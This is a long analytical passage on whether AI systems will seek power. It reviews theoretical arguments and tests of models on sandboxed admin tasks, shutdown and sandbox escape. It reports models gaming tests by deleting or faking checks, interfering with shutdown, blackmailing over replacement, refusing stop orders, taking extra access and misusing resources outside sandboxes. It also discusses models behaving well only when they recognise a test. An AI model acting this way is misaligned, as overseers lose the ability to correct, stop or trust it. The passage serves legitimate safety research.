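### Random desires and Russian roulette

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow reaches a more sceptical conclusion from a similar starting point. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with randomly sampled desires, and asks which choices she is likely to make.

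For a single decision with no later choices, he answers that she is as likely to prefer one option to another as the reverse, even if one involves gathering resources and the other involves dancing. This is compatible with the four-ending case, where carrying on gave the agent an advantage only because it could then choose between three endings.

Gallow also lets Sia care about how she reaches a result. For example, she might want to calculate the digits of π without stopping to seize anything. Turner and colleagues' setting leaves out such desires if its states don't record which action led to them. Including these desires also makes Tarsney's conditions harder to satisfy. Getting the digits honestly and stealing a computer to get them become different outcomes, so stealing no longer lets Sia reach every outcome she could reach honestly.

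Gallow does find three biases in Sia's choices:

- She tends to choose options that leave less to chance. An uncertain option averages over many outcomes, good and bad, so it is less likely to come out on top. In his illustration with three options, the most predictable has about a 38% chance of being chosen and the least predictable about 29%.
- In many simple decisions she tends to keep her present desires, as Bostrom expected. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes this, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.
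- She tends to choose options that allow more choices later.

The last bias is the closest to what Turner and colleagues found, but it doesn't always favour survival. Gallow imagines offering Sia a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Because the safe option leads to no further choices and roulette may lead to many, an agent with random desires is more likely to play roulette, other things being equal.

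It is also unclear what these biases would mean for people. Getting rid of people might remove a threat to Sia's plans, but Gallow points out that other deliberating agents also create choices, so she might face fewer choices in a world without people. He finds "grains of truth" in instrumental convergence but thinks most of the thesis is false. In his view, we need evidence about the desires AI systems will actually have.

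### From perfect agents to trained ones

Real AI systems aren't optimal, so two later papers tried to drop the assumption that they are. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaced it with retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever it picks from the first set, some rearrangement of its settings would make it pick from the second.

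"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" uses a simplified Pac-Man game with three endings: dying to a ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways. Death is the best ending in two of them, and a piece of fruit is the best in the other four. The argument no longer assumes that the agent always finds the best ending, only that changing its settings can redirect it from death to fruit.

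This covers many decision-makers, including one that picks an ending at random and so gets a piece of fruit two thirds of the time without aiming at anything. That breadth makes the theorem more general, but it also means that some of what counts as a tendency to seek power under the theorem arises only because there are more ways to stay alive than to die.

Turner and Tadepalli argue that better training methods tend to be more retargetable. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an older method called DQN never learned to leave the first room. Changing the rewards for objects elsewhere could not make it leave, because it never found those objects. A method that explores better would find a sword a few rooms away. The agent could then stay in the first room if a key there were worth more than the sword, and would leave if we swapped their values.

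By this reasoning, a weak system may accept shutdown only because it can't work out how to avoid it, and more capable systems may behave differently. But this conclusion requires Turner and Tadepalli to assume that different rewards in training would give the system correspondingly different internal goals, an assumption they call speculative. They also say that their results are not a concern if the system shares human interests, and don't apply if its decisions aren't retargetable.

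Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, took training into account by considering every goal for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. For the coin agent, these goals include both getting the coin and reaching the coin's usual spot. They then asked what such an agent would do if it had the chance to shut down in a completely new situation.

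Suppose a goal makes shutdown the agent's best choice. If we swap the high reward for shutdown with the reward for another new state that the agent could visit repeatedly, continuing becomes the better choice, because in this model the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. Neither state appeared in training, so the new goal fits the training record as well as the old one.

If there are *n* suitable states, each goal that favours shutdown is matched with at least *n* goals that don't. The share of goals that lead the agent to avoid shutdown is therefore at least *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 75% for three such states and 99% for 99.

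The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, chosen at random from all the goals consistent with its training. It also assumes that the world has a finite number of states and actions, that rewards are never negative, and that the agent cares enough about the future. The agent must also be unable to return from the new situation to any state it met in training.

The assumption that rewards are never negative matters because, otherwise, shutting down might be a good way to stop losing reward. The random pick is the most important assumption. A model that had accepted shutdown in a thousand training situations might well accept it in the next, because what it learned had carried over. The proof excludes this possibility by assuming that training did nothing to determine the value of the new shutdown state.

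*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about how agents treat human override, makes a similar criticism. Krakovna and Kramar replaced the assumption that the agent is optimal with the assumption that it acquires a goal compatible with its training, which is also an idealisation. *The Veto Variable* also cites Turner's own argument that trained systems don't necessarily try to maximise the reward that shaped them.

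Turner later criticized some arguments for catastrophic risk. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he says he sees no good evidence that future language models would become an existential risk without being prompted to pursue a large-scale task. He does worry about people turning models into agents and giving them such tasks, and about competitive pressure to automate economic decisions.

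### What the theorems license

The theorems show that an agent can seek power without a human-like craving for it. An agent with an arbitrary goal will often avoid an irreversible shutdown because it could do more by carrying on. Developers therefore can't assume that a capable agent will accept shutdown unless something in its design or training gives it a reason to. Turner and colleagues claim no more than this for real systems, and state that they haven't proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

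These results don't provide a forecast, because they don't establish how often training leaves a system with an arbitrary goal. Suppose that, with probability *p*, training gives a model a goal that leads it to allow shutdown, and otherwise leaves it with a random goal in the four-ending case. The model then avoids shutdown with probability 0.75(1 − *p*), which is 75% if *p* is 0 and 0.75% if *p* is 0.99.

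Better theorems would hardly change that last figure. With 99 other endings instead of three, it would rise only from 0.75% to 0.99%. With three other endings, reducing *p* from 0.99 to 0.9 would raise it to 7.5%. The chance therefore depends mostly on *p*, which we can estimate only from evidence about trained systems. It also applies to each model rather than each run, because copies of a model share the same weights. If training had failed in this way, thousands of copies might resist shutdown in the same situation.

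## From useful to pursued

The theorems don't establish how likely training is to produce a system that seeks power. Carlsmith estimated this in 2021 as part of an argument that AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, which he loosely defines as an event that drastically reduces how well humanity's future could go. He gave each of the argument's six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

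| Premise | Probability | What Carlsmith based it on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that plan, understand what power would bring them, and outdo the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or hacking | 65% | His own forecast of AI progress |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | Many valuable tasks seem to need planning, though collections of specialised systems might do instead |
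| 3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | Developers have little direct control over a model's goals, but training hard against visible power-seeking might go a long way |
| 4. Some of these systems will seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Some developers will be careless, but smaller incidents should give warning first |
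| 5. This will grow until practically all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | A trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina |
| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | A current view on a premise he hadn't thought about very much |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to 5%. He called the estimate "highly-unstable". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also pointed out that the people he talks to most about the subject tend to worry about it already.

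Carlsmith repeated his raised estimate of more than 10% in a shorter version of the argument, published in 2025 in the book *Essays on Longtermism*. That November he moved from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to Anthropic, to help design the document that sets out how Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's future, which is a broader claim than the six premises.

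Companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so the first two premises look much more likely to be true than they did in 2021. If we raise both to 100% and leave the others unchanged, multiplying the probabilities gives 9.9%.

Thorstad argues that the third and fourth premises depend on instrumental convergence. Their defenders support the fourth by arguing that power is valuable for many different goals, and the third by arguing that it is hard to find a useful goal for which power would not be valuable. The overall probability depends heavily on these two premises. A reader who treats the first two premises as certain would get 38% if also certain of the third and fourth, but about 2.5% if they halved Carlsmith's figures for them.

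Carlsmith's own version of the thesis covers only misaligned systems. If a system makes strategic plans towards a goal that its designers didn't intend, he expects it to seek power in some situations too. To show that pursuing an unintended goal is a different fault from seeking power, he imagines a system that runs the electricity grid for two towns and, during certain storms, supplies only town A. People in town B might suffer badly, but the system has gained no new control. It would be far more dangerous if it broke into other computers to work out how to supply town A better, or resisted the engineers who came to disconnect it. Carlsmith expects the first fault to lead to the second by default, but he regards this as an empirical claim that could be false.

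### Three claims about power

Thorstad breaks the thesis into claims of increasing strength:

1. Power would help with a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue it.
3. They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Bostrom originally moved from the first claim to the second in a single sentence, as though the first implied the second. Thorstad argues that it doesn't, using the example of a bank he wouldn't rob even if he could get away with it.

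He does pursue money in milder ways, since he hopes for a salary every month. The second claim is therefore true to a modest degree of him and most people, but the third is true of hardly anyone. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people expect to fail at world domination, but also because most find the prospect unappealing.

Carlsmith responds to the argument that AI systems may not seek power because most people don't. Most people don't try to found a billion-dollar company, because the effort is too great for the likely return, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He infers that people look unambitious mainly because power is hard for them to get, since they have roughly the same abilities as their neighbours and live under laws that others enforce. A much more capable system might be able to gain power with as little effort as picking up the cheque.

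This argument works well against the observation that few people seek great power. It doesn't answer Thorstad's bank example, because he has already assumed that he would get away with the robbery. His aversion to robbery, which earlier sections called *c*, stops him. Carlsmith doesn't deny that such aversions exist, and he lists ethical constraints among the things that hold people back. The two philosophers disagree mainly about whether training will give AI systems something that restrains them in the same way in situations the training didn't cover.

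Carlsmith considers whether training could give a system the habit of never considering plans that involve unauthorised power, even if its goals were slightly wrong. People seem to have similar habits, since few consider murder to get a promotion. Carlsmith replies that murder would rarely serve their aims anyway, so they lose little by never thinking about it, and he expects that people in violent and lawless places think about it more. A system with the habit would have to understand what power could do for it, yet ignore this whenever it planned. He calls this "a delicate dance", though he accepts that it may prove easy to train.

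In an OpenAI experiment, simulated agents that weren't trained for restraint learned to take an object that was of no direct use to them. Two teams played hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. Researchers rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with the blocks, and the seekers learned to use a ramp to get over the barricade. The hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it in their room.

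The agents had no built-in interest in ramps, so the experiment supports the step from the first claim to the second. But the researchers seem to have designed the game to test whether agents would learn to use tools, and it had no rule against taking ramps, so the experiment is weak evidence about agents whose developers penalise them for taking things.

### How training can reward overstepping

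A system can learn to overstep its limits even when developers penalise it for doing so. The most direct route is reward hacking. Carlsmith describes an agent that researchers rewarded for picking up apples in a simulated world. The reward mechanism depended on the positions of certain blocks, and the agent learned to move them, which changed its score without helping it pick up apples.

The same thing could happen to an agent that writes software if its reward depends on automatic tests that it can edit. The agent would gain nothing from other people's machines in themselves, only from controlling whatever produces its score. But if the score comes from a computer that the agent has no permission to touch, the agent would have a reason to gain control of that computer.

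A system can also learn to value the means of completing its task for their own sake. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It came to pursue keys as well as chests, and in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Keys had been useful only for opening chests, so training had turned an instrumental goal into a final one.

Carlsmith notes that this could happen with power. If more access went with high scores during training, a system might come to seek access for its own sake. The earlier calculations would then understate the danger, because in them extra machines are worth only what they add to the chance of finishing a task. A system that valued machines for their own sake would still have a reason to take more after the task was done.

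Rewarded persistence is harder to separate from what developers want. An agent that gives up at the first error message is of little use, so training favours persistence. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate where this might lead with Sable, a fictional AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, training on hard problems gave Sable tendencies to seek knowledge and skill, to probe the boundaries of every problem and never to waste a scarce resource. Sable isn't evidence, but developers have rewarded exploration directly in real agents. Carlsmith reports that it helps to give agents playing Montezuma's Revenge an extra reward for finding things they can't predict.

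Whether persistence turns into overstepping depends on what the reward penalises. Suppose every permitted way to finish a training task is blocked, but one forbidden way would work. Stopping earns 0. The forbidden way earns 1 if the grading software misses the violation and −*P* if the software detects it. If the software detects a share *d* of violations, the forbidden way earns (1 − *d*) − *dP* on average, which is more than stopping earns whenever *d* is below 1/(1 + *P*).

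If the penalty is as large as the reward, the grader has to catch half of all violations to stop training from reinforcing them, or a tenth if the penalty is nine times as large. Training can reinforce violations even if the agent never estimates its chance of being caught, because the algorithm strengthens whatever scored well. The agent may then carry the habit into its real work.

A heavier penalty therefore helps, but an agent penalized for the violations that graders caught might learn either to respect limits or to avoid only the kinds of violation that graders catch. Both lessons fit the training record equally well, just as getting the coin and going to the coin's usual spot did.

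### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect full control

Any of these failures could make a system take more than it should, but none implies that it would try to take everything. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, would do so. They reach this conclusion by asking what would be left for people once it had pursued its goals.

*If Anyone Builds It* predicts that a superintelligence built with current methods would care about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things". Developers wouldn't have chosen these goals, and letting people live freely would not be the best way to achieve any of them. The system would not need to hate anyone, because the problem the book describes is indifference.

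Some of the system's goals would probably be open-ended, so more resources would always serve them better, and it would have a reason to avoid sharing resources with other superintelligences. People who had built one superintelligence could build another, so the system would also have a reason to stop them, and to do so quickly because it wouldn't control when a rival arrived. It would prefer plans that were more likely to work, and those usually leave few important decisions to other agents. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a group of superintelligences would reason the same way about newcomers, so having several wouldn't protect people either.

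In this argument, full control results from many ordinary preferences, none of which is a desire to rule. The argument is therefore hard to answer by pointing out that nobody would train a system to want world domination. The authors think a superintelligence that cared deeply about people is possible, but they don't expect a race between developers to produce one.

A system might stop well short of taking everything if all its goals were limited, meaning that each could be fully satisfied, rather than open-ended. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that a system with even one unsatisfied preference remains unsatisfied, however many of its other preferences are met. Suppose a system has 100 goals, each with an independent 99% chance of being limited. The probability that all 100 are limited is only about 37%. With 1,000 goals, it is about 0.004%.

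The chances may not be independent, though, because one training process produced all the goals and might limit them all in the same way. The sum also includes preferences about how the system gets its results. Someone who wants unlimited money but is strongly averse to theft still doesn't rob banks. For the argument to hold, the system must either lack such aversions or have goals that outweigh them.

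Thorstad says a catastrophe would require one of two kinds of misalignment. Either the system gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or it gives that harm some weight but values another goal so much that the achievable gains outweigh it. An agent that hoards keys isn't an example of either kind.

Yudkowsky and Soares mainly have the first possibility in mind. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from If Anyone Builds It, acknowledges that a superintelligence would give up little by sparing humanity, but it would give up something, so it would need some reason to do so. In the podcast interview *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, Yudkowsky said that using up the Earth's readily available energy would let such a system start colonising the universe slightly earlier. He agreed that it would need to care about people only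 "by a very tiny fraction" to spare them.

This concession matters for today's models, which behave as though they care about people much more than that. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* warns against reading too much into such behaviour. A system that acts kindly 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% kind, because it could have many other reasons for acting that way. The care would also have to be of the right sort. The piece describes a superintelligence with every human value except a liking for novelty, which might make everyone relive the same best day forever. It treats this outcome as unlikely, but the example shows that caring about people is not a single quantity.

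Limited goals may be useful before anyone builds a superintelligence. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that developers could satisfy a model's unintended preferences, such as a preference not to be retired, when doing so is easy. The proposal is meant for a model that mostly aims to help. Redwood Research warns that the model might try less hard as a result, and that the method would stop being safe once AI systems were vastly more powerful than humanity, even if their preferences were still easy to satisfy.

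The third claim therefore depends on a system's situation as well as its goals. Carlsmith (2025), in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, sets three conditions for serious concern. The system must be able to plan, its motives must extend over long periods, and seeking power must be its best option given the chance of success. The superintelligence in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument meets the last condition almost by definition, but an agent that operators can reliably stop may not meet it, whatever its goals.

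### Whether understanding a limit is enough

Older examples of misalignment often involve a machine that takes an instruction too literally. Thorstad quotes one from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, the system gives every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to run its trials.

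Thorstad tried this on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which he says was far from the best model available. He asked it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused, explaining that the point of curing cancer was to save lives and reduce suffering. He also asked about collecting keys and ignoring chests, which the model called inefficient.

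Thorstad concludes that nobody can assume a superintelligent system would understand human instructions so poorly. He cites Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that language models' grasp of morality makes them much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal. Thorstad also expects the range of wrongly learned goals to narrow as systems become more capable and train on more varied situations. A model trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge has far more evidence that keys are for opening chests than an agent that has only seen one simple game.

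This is a good answer to Russell's story, and to any argument that relies on a system misunderstanding what people mean. But Carlsmith had already said he expected capable systems to understand what people want, because that understanding makes them more capable. He thinks the difficulty is getting them to pursue those wants for their own sake. He imagines training sophisticated agents to get bananas in a world full of people. They might learn exactly what people mean by good behaviour, and behave well whenever someone gave them bananas for it, while still caring only about bananas.

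Human approval could play the same role as the bananas. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that training data don't clearly distinguish being helpful from getting the user to press the thumbs-up button, and that modern models are in practice learning to get the thumbs-up. A model that sought approval would need an excellent understanding of human norms, and it would also give the right answer about the tumours.

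Carlsmith makes a similar point in his later account of his work at Anthropic. Developers can easily write a rule that amounts to "seriously, do not take over the world", but the argument he finds more persuasive is that the hard part is building systems that obey their written rules at all.

GPT-4o's refusal is some evidence about what motivates it, since the same network that produces its answers would also choose its actions if developers made it into an agent. But Thorstad's question was hypothetical and the right answer was obvious. The model gave up nothing by refusing, and training rewards that kind of answer. An agent is in a different position when it is halfway through a long task and has no permitted way to finish, but has easy access to a forbidden one. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were much newer than GPT-4o and would very probably have passed Thorstad's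 test.

Understanding still matters, because training can reinforce only behaviour that a system can produce, and a system can't reliably respect a limit that it doesn't recognise. Language models start with understanding that the agents in the older experiments lacked, but developers still need to find out what the models do when respecting a limit means failing.

### Goals that end with the task

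The other main objection is that language models don't have open-ended goals unless someone trains or instructs them to. Once a model has translated a letter, for example, it has no remaining goal that power would help it achieve. Turner likewise doubts that language models are dangerous when nobody has given them a large-scale task. Carlsmith also accepts that short-term goals seem to give a system reasons to seek power in fewer situations.

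One traditional answer, from Bostrom, is that even a small task can lead to excess. Nautilus' *Scary AI Is More Fantasia Than Terminator* illustrates this with *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water and the workshop floods. As with the paperclips, the argument fails if the system treats the excess as bad, and a language model that understands requests as well as Thorstad suggests would probably treat a flood that way.

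A system can cross a limit to complete an ordinary task without seeking power as such. Carlsmith's essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* counts a system as trying to take over only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help it take over. Suppose the bookkeeping agent from the first section uses the finance director's credential to pay an overdue invoice, and then stops. By this definition it hasn't attempted a takeover, but it has still moved money without authority.

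Modest goals therefore give little reason to doubt the second claim, but much more reason to doubt the third. An agent that breaks a rule to pay an invoice has no reason to keep the credential afterwards, to hide copies of itself, or to help another agent with a different job. Carlsmith's fourth premise concerns the total damage from many systems, so many unconnected violations might count towards it if they did enough damage. His fifth premise requires much more. Thousands of agents breaking rules for unrelated tasks wouldn't control anything unless they came to share an aim or people lost the ability to undo what the agents had done.

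The objection also relies on developers continuing to give systems short tasks. A firm might want an agent to run a warehouse for a year or make a product profitable, and either goal gives the agent lasting uses for money and influence. Carlsmith's second premise rests on commercial incentives like these. Even if open-ended goals arise only when developers train for them, developers may do so because systems with those goals sell.

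### Observations that would favour each side

Both sides expect capable models to understand the rules, so a model's ability to recite them is little evidence for either side. We learn more from what models do when a rule is in their way, and from what they do afterwards.

| Situation | Would support the case for concern | Would support the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| No permitted route leads to success | More capable models break limits more often, including limits they can state correctly | More capable models more often stop and report the problem |
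| Developers train against one kind of violation | Models switch to violations that graders miss | Violations also fall in situations unlike those in training |
| The task is finished, but extra access is still available | Agents keep the access or collect more | Agents leave it alone or give it back |
| One model works on many unrelated tasks | Its violations serve a common aim | Each violation serves only the task in hand |

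The first two situations bear on whether models pursue power at all, and the last two on how far they would go. A single break-in, however serious, can show that a model is capable of overstepping for a task, but not how often this happens. It also provides little evidence about a common aim unless investigators find that the model took things that were useless for the task.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well for years after deployment, because openly seeking power would not yet be worth the risk of being corrected. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of safety the more easily the system can recognise a test.

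Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aligned model passes 99.9% of tests, while a misaligned one passes every test it recognises and half of those it doesn't. If the misaligned model recognises 90% of tests, it passes 95% overall. The aligned model is then about 2.7 times as likely to pass twenty tests in a row, so twenty passes are useful evidence. If the misaligned model recognises 99% of tests, it passes 99.5% overall, and the aligned model is only 1.08 times as likely to pass all twenty. Testers would learn more from a few tests that the model didn't recognise than from hundreds that it did.

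## How often tested models take more than a task needs

To measure how often a model oversteps, testers must first decide what a task needs. Suppose an agent must create an account for an auditor who will only read a computer's log files. The task needs one new account with permission to read the logs. If the agent also gives itself permanent administrator rights, it has taken more than the task needs, even if it never uses those rights. The testers run many such tasks, leave the agent free to take more than the minimum, and count the tasks in which it does.

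Capability tests check whether a model can do something at all, so testers tell it to try, give it good tools and allow it many attempts. One success may be enough to show that it can. In a propensity test, testers can't ask for the behaviour they are looking for, and the result is a rate that depends on the tasks as well as the model. A low rate is weak evidence of a low propensity if the agent had no way to take more than the task needed, or didn't notice that it could.

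### Seven models as system administrators

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) used this method on seven models, each acting as the administrator of a sandboxed Linux computer. They chose tasks that an agent could finish by ordinary means but where extra access might look useful. In each run, a model was given ten tasks in a row, with up to 25 steps for each, and received feedback on its performance throughout. Each model did ten runs under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

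In the four conditions, the instructions included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of the automatic checks on its work, a warning that people would review its methods for shortcuts, both, or neither.

The researchers looked for five kinds of power-seeking:

- **Self-preservation**, such as resisting shutdown or arranging to keep running.
- **Increasing autonomy**, such as giving itself permissions that the job doesn't need.
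- **Resource acquisition**, such as hoarding computing power or collecting unnecessary data.
- **Environment modification**, such as changing the machine without authorisation, or stretching the task to justify doing so.
- **Strategic concealment**, such as altering records to hide what it has done.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the seven models, acted as the judge and read the record of every task. It flagged 51 tasks, or 1.82%. Two human annotators then reviewed the flagged tasks and agreed that 40 of them involved power-seeking. When real cases are this rare, even a few false alarms make a large difference, so Azarm and colleagues corrected the rates with a standard formula:

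corrected rate = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of tasks the judge flagged, q₀ is the share of harmless tasks it passed, and q₁ is the share of real cases it flagged. The researchers put q₀ at 0.996 and q₁ at 1, which lowers the overall rate to about 1.4%.

| Model | Corrected rate of power-seeking | Specification gaming, average score from 0 to 1 | Resistance to goal modification, average score from 0 to 1 |
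|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.022 | 0.713 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0.027 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.009 | 0.029 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 0.089 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.084 | 0.340 |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.018 | 0.295 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% | 0.005 | 0 |

All seven models date from 2025 or early 2026, so the results provide little evidence about the more capable models that companies were selling by the end of 2026.

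More than half of the confirmed power-seeking came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. It could see the names of upcoming jobs, and after finishing one it sometimes started the next without instructions, guessing what the job required. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of this to hallucination, in which a model treats something it has made up as real. The other six models had an average power-seeking rate of only about 0.7%.

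The averages also combine easy tasks with hard ones, where the judge flagged power-seeking more often. It flagged 1.0% of tasks that took five steps or fewer, but 8.7% of those that took 16 to 20. We would expect roughly this pattern if models seek more power as they run out of permitted methods. But Gemini's hallucinations may explain part of the increase, and four of the other models showed no significant trend.

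Low rates could also mean that the judge was bad at spotting power-seeking. To check, the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, go beyond its tasks and carry on despite signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs. This shows that the judge could recognise blatant power-seeking, but is weaker evidence that it would catch an agent that took slightly more than it needed and gave a plausible reason.

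The value of 1 for q₁ also depends on the researchers' assumption that the tasks they didn't check were harmless. Annotators checked a random 51 of the 2,749 tasks that the judge had passed, then some more, and found nothing wrong. On its own, a clean sample of 51 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a miss rate of up to 5.7%, or about 157 missed tasks, almost four times the number they confirmed. The additional checks narrow this range. The researchers also tuned the judge to ignore some unneeded uses of administrator rights if they were standard practice, so the count leaves out some excess.

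### Cheating on hard tasks

Some models cheated more often than they sought power. The two GPT models did the most of this cheating, which is called specification gaming or reward hacking. GPT-5.2 struggled for 15 steps to set up a server, then deleted the script that would have tested it. GPT-5 mini couldn't build a piece of database software, so it made a fake program that gave the answers needed to pass the tests.

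Neither model gained lasting access by cheating, so a strict count of power-seeking would exclude both cases. But both models had interfered with how people were checking their work. An agent rewarded for passing tests may have a reason to control whatever produces its score. These models already had that control, so they didn't need to take over anything else.

Grok 4 Fast had the cleanest record, partly because it gave up on difficult tasks after four or five steps, whereas other models kept going until they started to cheat. Under its best condition, it completed only 43% of its tasks, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2. Developers want agents that persist, so they can't count on giving up early to prevent cheating in the products they sell.

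### Refusing to stop

In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported that some OpenAI models interfered with a shutdown mechanism, sometimes after being told to allow the shutdown. The same year, Anthropic tested models from several companies in a fictional scenario where a firm planned to replace them, and many tried to blackmail the executive responsible.

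Critics called these scenarios contrived. The experimenters had presented the model with a threat and a way to avert it, and in the blackmail experiment they had left it few harmless alternatives. Such experiments show that a model can behave this way, but they can't measure how often a model would meet such a situation in ordinary work.

In SysAdmin, where the jobs were more ordinary, the threat of termination did not increase power-seeking overall. The judge flagged 14 of 700 tasks when nothing was added to the instructions and 7 of 700 when only the threat was added, a difference small enough to be chance. Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat by going back to repair earlier jobs when its pass rate fell below 70%. Its stated reason was to avoid termination, and the researchers never saw it conceal anything or give itself more permissions. Doing more of the assigned work to avoid termination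 is a very mild form of self-preservation, but the agent was still acting outside the task it had just been given.

The results were less reassuring when the researchers ordered models to stop. They sometimes interrupted a model with a security alert telling it to abandon its task. The alert included a verification code mentioned in the model's original instructions. Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts because it thought someone had stolen the code and was trying to trick it. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and sometimes demanded a signed message, which the set-up had no way to provide. Grok 4 treated some alerts as attempts to get round its safety rules.

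This has an innocent explanation. Attackers send agents false instructions, so developers want models to be suspicious of unexpected ones. The alert also came in the same form as an ordinary user's message, because the researchers couldn't send Claude a message with higher authority mid-conversation. But in a real emergency, a refusal made out of caution would leave operators no better off than any other refusal.

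Azarm and colleagues scored these refusals as resistance to goal modification and left them out of the power-seeking rates, although their own definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination. If refusing a valid order to stop counted as power-seeking, the rates for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 would no longer look small. The main result of 0 to about 5% therefore depends on treating the refusals as a problem of verifying orders. That is reasonable for this set-up, but it would be harder to defend if models kept refusing after developers had given them a reliable way to check an order.

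### A sandbox with a way out

Administrators' jobs don't always give a model a tempting reason to leave its sandbox. Anthropic tested newer models in sandboxes it had deliberately weakened. When it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, the company reported that the model escaped from sandboxes less often in controlled tests, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026). Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

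Two weeks later, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) described Anthropic's test in more detail. An agent got a routine task, and something outside its sandbox would help it finish. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports 26 kinds of faulty sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The instructions might stress urgency or tell the agent to search for something, but they never told it to leave the sandbox or authorised it to use what was outside. A stronger sandbox surrounded each weak one to protect real systems.

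The testers distinguished between reaching outside the sandbox, using what was there, and using it without a reasonable justification. They counted only unjustified use as misaligned. Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, gives the rate of misuse as 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 0.6 to 1.6% for the latest models. Mythos 5.1, which came between them, had a rate of 12.7%.

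The rate of misuse therefore fell by more than 90% over a few model releases. Since Mythos 5.2 was also the stronger model, this is good evidence that a developer can reduce this behaviour without making its models less capable. It also counts against the view that overstepping must increase with capability.

The fall is much weaker evidence that the newer models are generally averse to breaking limits. The latest models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21 to 32% of scenarios, but they mostly stopped using what they found. According to 杨, Anthropic isn't sure what caused the improvement, but its researchers think that examples of good behaviour and practice at respecting boundaries during training may have helped. A model that has practised on situations like those in the test could do well on it but behave worse in situations that nobody anticipated.

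Attempts to reach outside the sandbox also fell by 68 to 96% when the testers described the sandbox and its limits, and told the agent to stop and report if it lacked permission. The latest models then made such attempts in about 2% of scenarios or fewer. Much of the overstepping may have happened because the agent was unsure where the limits were, or treated an unstated limit as open to interpretation. When the testers also added a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on actions before they ran, misuse fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5.

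Anthropic warns against reading any of these figures as rates for real use. The scenarios were unusually tempting, which should raise the rates, and they ran without the safeguards that come with the company's products. They also covered only the temptations that the testers thought of.

### Agents inside four companies

Developers often use their most capable models internally before anyone else can. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined such models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to the models, including their unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) focuses on whether agents could start a rogue deployment, in which they run without anyone's knowledge.

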